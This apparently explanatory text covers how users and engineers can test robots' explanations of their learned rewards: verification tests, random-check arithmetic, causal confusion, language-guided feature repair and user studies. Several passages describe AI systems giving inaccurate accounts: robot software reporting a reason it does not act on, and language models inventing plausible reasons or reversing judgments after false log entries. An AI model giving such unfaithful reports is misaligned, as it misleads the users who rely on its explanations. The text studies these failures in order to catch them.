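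The choice of situation matters more than the number of runs. To check an explanation, the user should think of a rival, such as "it only avoids the person", and look for a layout where the two predict different movements. Both predict the wide detour in the teaching layout, so even a hundred runs there would not show which is right. If a robot writes out its reasons, an engineer can do the same kind of check by changing the text or the scene.

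Software can help with watching the robot. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, point out that simulation benchmarks mostly report how often a robot completes its task, which hides how narrowly it succeeded and which requirements it broke on the way. An arm that skims the laptop while delivering the coffee still counts as a success. Their tool monitors simulated robots against requirements, but someone still has to write the right ones in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measurements over time. If the cup must always stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop and its closest approach is 10 centimetres, the arm has missed the requirement by 20 centimetres.

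### Turning comparisons into a test

When the reward is a weighted sum, an engineer can calculate which situations are worth testing. *Value Alignment Verification*, by Daniel Brown and colleagues, describes how to build a short set of questions, like a driving test, that separates robots with the right aims from the rest.

Suppose a user's weights for two features are (0.6, 0.8) and a robot's are (0.8, 0.6). The tester shows the robot trajectories A and B and asks which it prefers. Let w be the robot's weights and d be the features of A minus the features of B. The robot prefers A if w · d is positive and B if it is negative. The same rule with the user's weights gives the answer the user would want.

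| Feature difference d | By the user's weights | By the robot's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so B | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so A | Disagreement |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so A | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so A | Agreement |

Each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. With the difference d = (1, −1), the dividing line is where the two weights are equal. The user's weights lie on the side where the second is larger, so any robot whose weights lie on the other side fails. The difference (1, 0.5) also cuts the space in half, but the user's weights and this robot's lie on the same side of the line. After several comparisons, the only weights left are those that agree with the user's on every question.

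A comparison can expose this robot only if it trades one unit of the first feature for between 0.75 and 1.33 units of the second. If the tester picked directions for d at random, about 9% of comparisons would do this, and she would need 32 random comparisons for a 95% chance of including one that works. If she knows which rival weights she is worried about, she needs only one comparison.

Sometimes a very short test works for every robot. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot crossing a small island gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in the water. Two comparisons are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking around, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than in water.

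A tie should count as a failure. A robot with a weight of zero for everything rates all trajectories as equally good, so it never contradicts the user, but it could do anything.

### What a pass guarantees

The researchers prove that such a test can establish exact alignment, which means whatever the robot chooses to do is also best by the user's reward. The proof assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, that the robot always does what is best by its own reward, and that the tester knows the user's reward. The tester can then ask the robot for its weights, its rewards or values in particular states, or its preferences between trajectories. If there are five features, she can learn everything she needs about the weights from the rewards of at most five suitable states. The answers must also come from the reward function that drives the robot, which isn't certain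 if a separate program writes them.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the environment the tester built the test for. The coffee arm is perfectly aligned in the teaching layout, so it would pass every comparison there, but it becomes misaligned when someone moves the laptop.

Brown and his co-authors also prove that a test in two environments can establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, which nobody can do with a real kitchen.

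If the robot might not act rationally, watching its actions can never give certainty. A robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action passes ten checks about once in a thousand attempts. For this case, the researchers compared three rules of thumb for choosing the states to check. On random grid tasks, the most accurate rule took its states from trajectories designed to teach the user's reward, and it was almost always right. Checking every critical state, where a wrong action would be much worse than the right one, took many more questions because many of those states tested the same thing.

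Most users can't state their own weights, so the researchers had software ask a user about her preferences and turn her answers into a test. In a driving simulation with artificial users, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the user had answered. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right 72% of the time. That figure combines two kinds of error, passing a bad robot and failing a good one, and only the first is dangerous.

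### The arithmetic of random checks

Comparisons that test a rival explanation can, like chosen examples, miss a fault nobody has thought of, so the user should also check situations picked at random. If the robot departs from its explanation in a fraction p of situations, the probability that n random checks include at least one departure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Random checks | Departs in 5% of situations | Departs in 1% of situations |
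|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Twenty passes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a robot that acts differently from its explanation in 14% of situations would still pass all twenty checks about 5% of the time.

These figures hold only if the checks are independent and the situations are typical of those the robot will meet. Twenty deliveries across the same table with the same laptop in the same place are closer to one check than to twenty. The user must also recognise every departure she sees. If she recognises only half of them, twenty checks have a 40% chance of finding a 5% fault, rather than 64%, and she needs 119 checks for a 95% chance.

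A sensible plan is to start with a few comparisons between the explanation and its most likely alternatives, because a single comparison can be enough to decide between them. Random checks can follow, with more where a mistake would do more harm.

### Rejecting an explanation

A user can also check the explanation itself, without waiting for the robot to move. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) builds the robot's learning around this kind of check. Its example is a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers stopping for people walking dogs. The car might have learned to stop for people only, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for everything, including plastic bags. All four rules fit the data, but under the first two the car wouldn't stop for a dog on its own.

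The method works as a loop:

1. The tester picks a situation from the training data, and the robot reports its reward there and how much each feature contributed.
2. If the tester accepts the explanation, the software stores it as correct.
3. If she rejects it, the robot explains the same situation using another reward function that it considers possible, and she picks the better explanation. She can also write the correct one herself.
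4. The software updates its belief to fit both the original data and her feedback, and the robot explains itself again. The loop ends when she has accepted an explanation for every test situation.

This can reveal a fault even when the robot behaves perfectly. In the coffee arm's teaching layout, no movement could show that the laptop's weight is zero, but a list of contributions shows it immediately. The user would reject the list, and the arm might offer another in which the laptop counts for more than the person. She could correct the arm without moving the laptop or giving a new demonstration.

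In theory, a tester can remove all the ambiguity in a weighted sum by writing a single exact explanation, since this in effect supplies the weights. If she only ranks pairs of explanations, each ranking halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven would remove about 99% of them. This calculation assumes that the explanations vary randomly, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true in practice. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off only after 64 pieces of feedback for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

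The method was tested in five simulated tasks, each designed to mislead the robot. In one, coins and enemies always had the same colours during training but could have different colours afterwards. A robot that learned only from ranked trajectories earned an average reward of 0 once the colours could differ. With ranked explanations based on gradients, it averaged 29.1, close to the best possible 29.3, though its worst result was 17.7. More training data of the same kind could not replace the explanations, as accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

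The type of explanation mattered. The saliency maps in these experiments showed how strongly a feature affected the reward, but not whether the effect was positive or negative. In a task with lava, the maps correctly marked lava as important, but the robot still didn't reliably learn to avoid it. A tester who sees only that lava is important can't identify and reject a robot that is attracted to it.

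The method depends heavily on the judgement of human testers, but the paper reports no study with them. When a tester accepts an explanation, the software treats it as if she had written it and rules out every reward function that would give a different one. If the coffee user accepted a false list because it sounded right, the software could permanently rule out the reward function that matches her true preferences.

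### How well people spot a bad rule

People may be poor at this kind of judgement. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether a rule for a team of robots guaranteed victory in a simple game of capture the flag. The team had to avoid its opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants saw the starting positions and a rule in STL, shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They could answer that the rule guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lost.

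Each person judged 30 rules after some practice. On average, they judged 13.6 (45%) correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules in the study guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The participants were usually right about the good rules, but more often than not they also approved rules that allowed the team to lose. The researchers suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan and didn't look for losing ones. A user would make the same mistake by accepting the explanation "keeps clear of people" after picturing one safe delivery.

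Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to improve people's performance. The title suggests that people still found the logic difficult.

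The rules in the game were stricter and more complicated than a short list of weights, so 45% isn't an estimate of how often users would misjudge a coffee arm. The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over to the arm. Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed another group's data. In that study, people trained in logic judged whether single sequences of events satisfied a rule. They were right more often, perhaps because of their training, because they had only two answers to choose from, or because a single sequence is easier to judge than every possible plan.

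Siu and his co-authors suggest showing several rules and asking which one is right, so that the user can't simply approve the only one she sees. They also suggest showing each rule next to examples of the behaviour it produces. Neither idea was part of their experiment.

Another option is to show the user examples of behaviour instead of rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only labels each example as acceptable or unacceptable and, if she can, answers questions in ordinary language. The software picks examples that some of the remaining candidate rules allow and others forbid, and each label eliminates the candidates that don't fit it. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, twenty labels would be enough to find the right rule among a million. However, a wrong label could eliminate the right rule.

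### Repairing features through language

A failed check shows the user that something is wrong but not what to change. The robot may lack a feature, define one too narrowly or respond to something irrelevant. It may instead have the right features but give them the wrong weights.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to repair the list of features after a spoken or typed correction. Suppose a kitchen robot measures only its distances from the goal and the fridge, and the user tells it, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX makes three kinds of edit, always in the same order:

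- **Add.** The language model decides whether the existing features can explain the correction. They can't, so it proposes distance from the stove and writes code to measure it.
- **Generalise.** It infers the purpose of the correction, which is to avoid burns, and broadens "stove" to "heat source", so the robot will also avoid a hot kettle.
- **Mask.** It goes through the features one by one and removes any that are irrelevant to the task, such as distance from the fridge.

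The robot then uses demonstrations to learn new weights for the edited list. The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simulated navigation tasks, scoring the results from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best.

| Method | Only an addition needed | Only generalising needed | All three edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE, which only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
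| Start with a long list and only remove features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Rewrite the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The last row shows that the language model did much worse when it had to make all the edits at once, so the model alone isn't responsible for the improvement.

In a study with 12 people, participants saw a simulated arm's current movement next to the ideal one and typed corrections over five rounds. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had set the preferences and showed everyone the ideal movement, so participants didn't have to find the fault themselves before correcting it, as a user at home would.

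FLEX also repairs only the features. It doesn't use what a correction implies about how important each feature is, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on the laptop's weight. For the coffee arm, which already measures distance from the laptop, FLEX might correctly find that no feature is missing. The arm would still need new teaching in a layout that separates the laptop from the person.

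The robot can also generalise too far. If a user only wants to protect her laptop, the arm may take long detours around every phone and calculator. The researchers note that the language model handles common preferences well but personal or unusual ones poorly.

### Changing the scene instead of the movement

Some faults are easier to show by moving an object than by pushing the arm, because a push can change several features at once. With the method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the user replays the arm's movement in extended reality and moves a virtual laptop until she finds that same movement acceptable. Only the laptop's position changes, so the edit can only be about the laptop. If she moves it 30 centimetres further from the path, her score for the movement rises by 0.45 and the arm's score doesn't change.

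Scene edits can also express preferences that no movement of the robot could convey, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop on the table. But the designer has to choose a model that can represent such a preference. One model in the study considers only the robot's relation to each object, which makes it good at learning to avoid a laptop but unable to represent relations between two objects. Another represents those relations, but it learned to avoid a much wider area around the laptop than necessary.

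The user may also want the arm to avoid the laptop only when the arm is carrying an open cup. To teach this, the researchers combined ordinary corrections for an open cup with closed-cup examples that showed no preference. The models that represented relations between objects learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed. An older method that didn't distinguish open cups from closed ones learned the same rule for both.

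The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't known how well ordinary users would make them. They also left it to future work to infer how much a feature matters from the exact point at which a user finds the scene acceptable.

### Finding out what should not matter

A robot that copies actions from images has no list of features to edit. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to repair such a robot. In the paper's example, a household robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, but crashes into a coffee table when its user asks for her glass mug. From seeing the crash, she may wrongly conclude that the table caused the failure.

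The user demonstrates the right movement once. The software then edits the image of the starting scene, changing properties such as an object's colour, shape or material, and calculates what the robot would have done in each version. It looks for the fewest changes that would make the robot's actions match the demonstration at every step, within a set tolerance. If changing a mug from glass to ceramic is enough, for example, the software shows the user the failed movement next to the successful one.

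This counterfactual shows that the mug's material made the robot fail, but only the user can decide whether the material should matter. If she wants all mugs handled alike, she marks the material as irrelevant. The software then makes copies of her demonstration with the mug in every material it supports and retrains the robot on them. If she considers the glass object a cup rather than a mug, the material is relevant to her request, and the robot shouldn't learn to ignore it.

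Peng and colleagues tested the method with people on three kinds of simulated task. They report that the counterfactuals helped users identify irrelevant properties more accurately and that the robots needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. The method requires a list of properties that might matter and software that can edit them realistically. If the real cause, such as a reflection on the table, is missing from the list, the search may find nothing or identify a property that happens to have a similar effect. A wrong answer from the user is also risky. If she marks the material as irrelevant without thinking about grip, the robot may hold a thin glass as firmly as a steel mug.

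### Testing again after every update

A repair changes the robot, so the checks it passed before no longer prove anything about it. The language model behind FLEX also makes mistakes. In 105 trials of each type of edit, its error rate was 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit, and a series of five corrections would have a 61% chance of including one. FLEX's high scores show that not every wrong edit does harm, but the user can't tell which ones do without testing.

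A repair can also break something that used to work. Suppose the coffee user corrects the arm until it protects the laptop, and its weights for laptop, person and path length change from 0, 2 and −1 to 2, 0 and −1. The arm now takes the detour in the teaching layout and the middle path when the laptop is at the far end, so it passes both of the user's existing tests. In a third layout, the laptop is equally far from both paths and only the person is in the way.

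| Path | From laptop | From person | Length | User's score | Original arm | Repaired arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Around the person | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The original arm would have gone around the person, as the user wants, but the repaired arm carries hot coffee past them, ten centimetres away.

After each update, the software should extract a new explanation, and the user should compare it with the old one to see which features have changed. She should repeat the tests the robot has already passed and add at least one for each feature the repair might have affected. Situations she used to correct the robot don't count as new evidence, because the software has already fitted its reward to them. The random checks also have to start over, so a user who wants a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 5% of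 situations needs 59 new ones.

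## How an explanation comes out wrong but plausible

When a check fails, the user needs to know whether the robot learned the wrong objective or misreported the one it learned. New teaching can correct a wrong objective, but it can't correct a false report, because the same software may misdescribe whatever the robot learns next.

The same sentence can have either fault. Suppose the laptop stands at the table's edge in every demonstration, so "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the edge" fit equally well. The user wants the cup kept away from the edge, where someone could knock it to the floor, but her robot arm has learned to avoid the laptop. It tells her, "I keep clear of the laptop." She agrees, because the statement is true and fits every movement she has seen. The distances in the table below are invented and in metres. Each score is the relevant distance minus the path length.

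| Layout and path | From edge | From laptop | Length | Score if the edge matters | Score if the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop at the edge, direct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Laptop at the edge, detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Laptop in the middle, along the edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Laptop in the middle, past the laptop | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

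In the teaching layout, both rules give the same scores, so the demonstrations gave no evidence for one over the other. When someone moves the laptop to the middle, the arm carries the cup along the edge. Its report was faithful to what it had learned, and the remedy is to demonstrate the task again in the new layout.

Suppose another user does want the laptop protected. Her robot arm has learned to avoid the edge, but its software also reports "I keep clear of the laptop", perhaps because the designer wrote that sentence for every wide path. When the laptop is in the middle, this arm carries the cup within ten centimetres of it. New demonstrations could correct the arm, but an engineer also has to repair the software, because otherwise the next report will be true only by chance.

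Moving the laptop exposes both faults. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, by Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, sorts robots' explanations by Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The lowest level is association, or noticing what occurs together. The next is intervention, such as moving the laptop, and the highest is working out what would have happened if things had been different. Demonstrations in a single layout show only association, however many there are.

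### How a confused reward passes its tests

*Causal confusion* occurs when a robot relies on a feature that merely accompanied the one that mattered. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so a software agent can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in neural networks that learn a reward from preference queries. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, software answered 52,326 queries according to a known true reward. The researchers tested the learned reward on comparisons left out of its training, then trained a robot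 to maximise it.

| Task | Unseen comparisons judged correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one (277 versus 124 in the feeding task), so poor training of the robots doesn't explain these failures.

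Most of the recorded feeding movements approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon backwards also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving backwards, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

The unseen comparisons didn't reveal this because they came from the same kind of movements and contained the same coincidences. A developer could truthfully tell a user that the feeding robot agrees with her in 98% of comparisons, and this would not warn her that it might move the spoon behind her head. Even small differences in accuracy can mislead. When the simulated users answered less reliably, some learned rewards scored as well as before or better on the unseen comparisons, but the robots trained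 on them did far worse.

The researchers chose tasks where they had found the problem, and no people answered the queries. The results therefore show how badly a well-tested reward can fail, but not how often such rewards fail.

### Using language to rule out inputs

A user often knows which of two correlated features she means and can name it in a few words. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses such words to resolve what the demonstrations leave ambiguous. In the paper, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot represents each moment with 19 numbers, which include the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

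A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the software adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here s is the original description, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same description with noise in number j, and mⱼ is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If the first user says "Stay away from the edge", the language model should mark the laptop's position as irrelevant. Suppose the noise then moves the laptop 30 centimetres further from the cup in the description. The reward for avoiding the laptop changes by 0.3 and incurs a penalty, while the reward for avoiding the edge doesn't change, so the penalty breaks the tie without a new demonstration.

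Hwang and colleagues' method performed up to 15% better than a network that receives the instruction as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, it cut the reward lost through poor choices of trajectory by 44.8%. With perfect relevance marks, the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's mistakes made the method less effective.

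Those mistakes depend on how clearly the user speaks. With clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", a language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the user meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. With the clarified instructions, the model missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. When it misses one, training pushes the robot to ignore something that matters.

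When the laptop is at the edge, comparing paths wouldn't clarify whether "Stay away" refers to the laptop or the edge, because the detour leads away from both. Relying on the user's agreement with the robot's report would be even riskier. If software treated her "yes" to "I keep clear of the laptop" as an instruction, it could mark the edge as irrelevant and train the arm to ignore it, even though the edge is the only thing she cares about.

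Relevance marks also can't correct the misuse of a relevant input. The feeding robot needs the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but it treated "further back" as "closer". Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't appear to help the feeding robot.

### A label that covers more than the sensor measures

A robot can have suitable weights and report them correctly, but still mislead its user through the name of a feature. Suppose the coffee arm's designer calls a feature "distance from person", but the software measures this distance only from the gripper. The screen shows that the arm stays 50 centimetres from the user. The gripper does stay that far away, but the elbow passes 10 centimetres from her shoulder. She believes the explanation because she naturally pictures the whole arm.

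More teaching may not help. If she demonstrates a wider path, the software may raise the weight and move the gripper further away, but the reward still has no penalty for bringing the elbow close to a person. The designer has to change either the label or the measurement. If the label were "distance from gripper to person", she would at least know that the elbow isn't measured. Measuring from the nearest point on the arm would give her the protection she thought she had.

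An engineer can test a label by keeping the measured part still and moving something else that the label seems to cover. For example, an arm with seven joints can usually swing its elbow while its gripper stays in place. If the elbow comes within 10 centimetres of a dummy and the screen still shows 50, the label is too broad.

Software that learns to recognise something can have the same fault. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated robot failures with known causes and trained classifiers to name the cause. When a robot failed to put an object into a container, the container was closed, too full or out of reach. A classifier that used camera images named the right cause 99.8% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 60.5% on camera angles it hadn't seen in training. It had learned where the container appeared in the picture, because one of the three causes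 moved the container. An engineer who trusted the 99.8% figure would have labelled the classifier's output "cause of failure".

### A summary that leaves out interactions

A list with one entry per feature cannot show that one feature's importance depends on another. Suppose a network has learned to keep the cup 40 centimetres from an open laptop but only 15 from a closed one. If the laptop is open in 80% of the situations that the software samples, the screen will show an average of 35 centimetres, which is correct and looks like a sensible safety margin. A user who closes her laptop will then expect 35 centimetres and get 15. The software should report the two cases separately.

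A user who changes only one thing at a time can miss an interaction, even if she tests carefully. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that opens a locked door by turning a key with one hand and pushing with the other. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned. In 119 failed attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of these attempts, and lowering the required force alone never did. Making both changes opened it every time.

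"One hand was late" and "the push was too weak" would each be a true explanation of any of these failures, but someone who tested them separately would probably reject both. In a wider set of 386 failures, a system that named a single cause repaired 211 within two tries. A system that corrected the most likely cause first, and then both causes together if that failed, repaired 297. So when neither change works by itself, the tester should try them together before ruling either out.

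Sometimes the learned reward itself doesn't capture how features interact. In the scratching task of Tien and colleagues, a scratch counted only if the robot touched the right place, had moved far enough since its last contact and didn't press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but didn't learn to combine them, even with more data. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. A faithful list of the original network's weights would still have shown the user sensible features.

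### A report that predates the latest update

An explanation that is accurate when the user checks it can be false an hour later if the robot has kept learning. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to imitate an agent and base their explanations on the tree's rules. They build the tree only once for each agent, which saves time when the agent is fixed, but the tree matches a robot's behavior less well as the robot continues to learn.

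An outdated report can also spoil the teaching. Suppose the user pushes the coffee arm away from the laptop, and the laptop's weight rises from 0 to 1.5, as she wants. The screen still shows 0 because the software made the summary that morning. She concludes that the arm didn't learn from the push and pushes again, which raises the weight to 3. The arm will now accept a detour twice as long as the longest she would accept for the same extra distance from the laptop.

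The user believes the old figure because it was right when she last tested it. The screen should therefore show when the software made the summary and when the robot last learned something. An engineer can also change a weight and check whether the summary reflects the change.

### When a language model fills the gaps

Many systems pass the robot's records to a language model, which turns them into prose. If the records don't contain the reason for an action, the model may supply one that would normally make sense. Suppose the coffee arm's log records a full cup, a laptop and a wide detour, but not the reason for the detour. The language model might still write, "I took the wide path to protect the laptop from the coffee."

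Zhang and colleagues measured this tendency in a simulated rescue where one robot clears rubble and another treats victims. Some robots cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they could, while others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments when both strategies led to the same next step and asked GPT-4 to explain the robot's action. For robots that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of 20 cases, with or without a record of recent observations and actions. It assumed that the robots were rescuing people, as most readers would. With the relevant rules from the decision tree, it was right in 18 of 20 cases.

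When the robots were putting rescue first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 12 of 20 cases with the record of their observations and actions, and in 14 without it. A developer who tested only robots that behaved as expected could have thought GPT-4 understood them when it was only assuming that they put rescue first. GPT-4 also sometimes made up more details with the record than without it. The researchers suggest that it was more cautious when it had no data.

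Other studies describe similar gap-filling. *HEAL* (2025) found that language models planning a robot's actions add missing steps or objects when the task doesn't match the scene. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) warns that a model might invent correlations between sensor readings to justify its conclusion, although its experiments produced no wholly fabricated explanations.

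Explanations of failures can also be wrong because the cause may not be visible. Pathak and Krishna showed six models images of a robot dropping an object and asked whether the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. The best model was right 34.3% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have scored 40%. A small classifier that used the robot's force measurements, which the models didn't receive, reached 98.6%.

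The models' expressions of uncertainty did not indicate whether they had enough information to answer. Qwen2.5-VL always answered "cannot be determined" when this was the last option. When it was the first option, the model chose it in only 3% to 6% of cases and picked the second option in 33 of 35, whatever that option was. It also rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 every time.

The researchers then summarised the force measurements in ten lines of text. Given only this text, four of the six models beat the 40% baseline, but the best reached only 54.3%. There were 35 test cases, so the four beat the baseline by only two to five correct answers. All six were fairly small, openly available models, and the researchers left tests of the leading models for later work.

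A model may also fail to state information that it represents internally. Bonin and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter model, which hand had been late, using three wordings of the question. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One wording scored about 0.97 for either hand, while another did no better than chance. A linear probe of the model's activations scored at least 0.98 for both hands. The same robot could therefore give a good or a useless explanation depending on how the developer worded the request.

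Errors in the log can also end up in the explanation. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a model correctly judged from images that a robot's right arm had not taken a pen from its left, then reversed its judgment after reading a false log entry.

Language models do much better when the record contains the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), they correctly answered 97.9% of questions about the structure of robot software. But 297 of the 300 wrong answers were to one type of question, so a user asking that type would have been much more likely to get a wrong answer than the average suggests.

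The reader can't easily tell a supported sentence from an invented one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that the two often match in tone and fluency. When Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to mark false or illogical statements, they found no significant link between the marks and the content GPT-4 had invented, though a study this small could have missed a weak link. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the accurate one, because it could have been true of a different robot.

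One remedy is to let the language model choose only the wording. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, use logical rules to derive a comparison of two plans, then have a language model make it shorter and clearer. They scored the results on length, readability and similarity in meaning to the original. A similarity score may hardly change when "laptop" becomes "tablet", so it can't replace checking each statement. *HEXAR* (2026) comes closer to such a check, because three of its authors independently compared robots' explanations with the known facts of each case, without knowing which system had written each one.

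The software should also be able to answer "unknown". *RoboGaze* (2026), a system that looks for faults in generated robot videos, includes categories for cases that the images can't settle. An engineer can test whether a model uses this option when it should by deleting the laptop from the coffee arm's log and asking for the explanation again. If the new explanation still mentions the laptop, that part isn't based on the log.

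The table covers the causes introduced in this section. Missing features, misleading questions and unfaithful reasoning traces can produce wrong explanations that are just as convincing, and they need the checks described in earlier sections.

| Cause | What the user hears | Why it convinces her | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated features, and the robot learned the wrong one | "I keep clear of the laptop," when she cares about the edge | It is true and fits every demonstration | Move the laptop to the middle and see whether the cup goes near the edge |
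| Correlated features, and the software reports the wrong one | "I keep clear of the laptop," when the arm avoids the edge | It fits every demonstration and matches her wishes | Move the laptop to the middle and see whether the cup goes near it |
| Label broader than the measurement | "I stay 50 centimetres away from you" | She pictures the whole arm | Swing the elbow towards a dummy while the gripper stays still |
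| Interaction left out | "I keep about 35 centimetres from the laptop" | The average is correct | Test with the laptop open and closed, and try changes together as well as singly |
| Report older than the last update | "The laptop makes no difference to me" | It was right when she last tested it | Compare the dates of the report and the last update, then extract a new report |
| Content invented by a language model | "I took the wide path to protect the laptop" | The details are real and the reason is sensible | Compare each statement with the log, then delete the laptop from the log and ask again |

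## Testing whether users understand or are only reassured

An explanation can describe the robot accurately and still teach the user nothing, because she misreads it or can't apply it to a new table. Only an experiment with people can show whether it informs them, and the result depends on what the researchers measure.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Suppose the coffee arm tells its user, "I keep the cup away from people. Laptops make no difference to my path." Researchers could test whether she correctly predicts the arm's path on a table she hasn't seen, or whether she teaches it better, for example by demonstrating in a layout that separates the laptop from the person. They could also test whether she lets it carry the cup when its path is safe and takes over when it isn't. Or they could ask her whether she likes the explanation and trusts the arm.

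Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. In the chair experiment, for example, people rated the monitor highest but taught the robot better with the headset and wristband.

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared people's trust in a robot and their ability to predict its actions with how well the robot performed. The robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a force-sensing glove. It combined a planner, which had learned the usual sequences of pushing, twisting and pulling, with a haptic model, which chose the next action based on the forces on the gripper. The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles and succeeded significantly more often with both components than with either alone. On the bottle with the most complex cap, which the robot had to pinch at specific points, the haptic model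 did better than the planner.

The researchers then showed videos of the real robot to 150 people in five groups. Everyone saw one success and one failure. Four groups also saw an explanation. One saw the planner's steps in real time, one saw the forces on the gripper, one saw both, and one saw a text summary at the end. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability from 0 to 100, then predicted its next action in a new video that had no explanation.

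| Explanation | Trust, compared with no explanation | Prediction, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Steps and forces | Higher (p = 0.019) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.036) |

The text summary helped people predict what the robot would do but didn't raise their trust in it. The display of forces neither helped people predict the robot nor raised their trust, although the robot relied on those forces to open the hardest bottle. A designer who chose explanations by their effect on trust would therefore leave out the forces, which often determined whether the robot succeeded.

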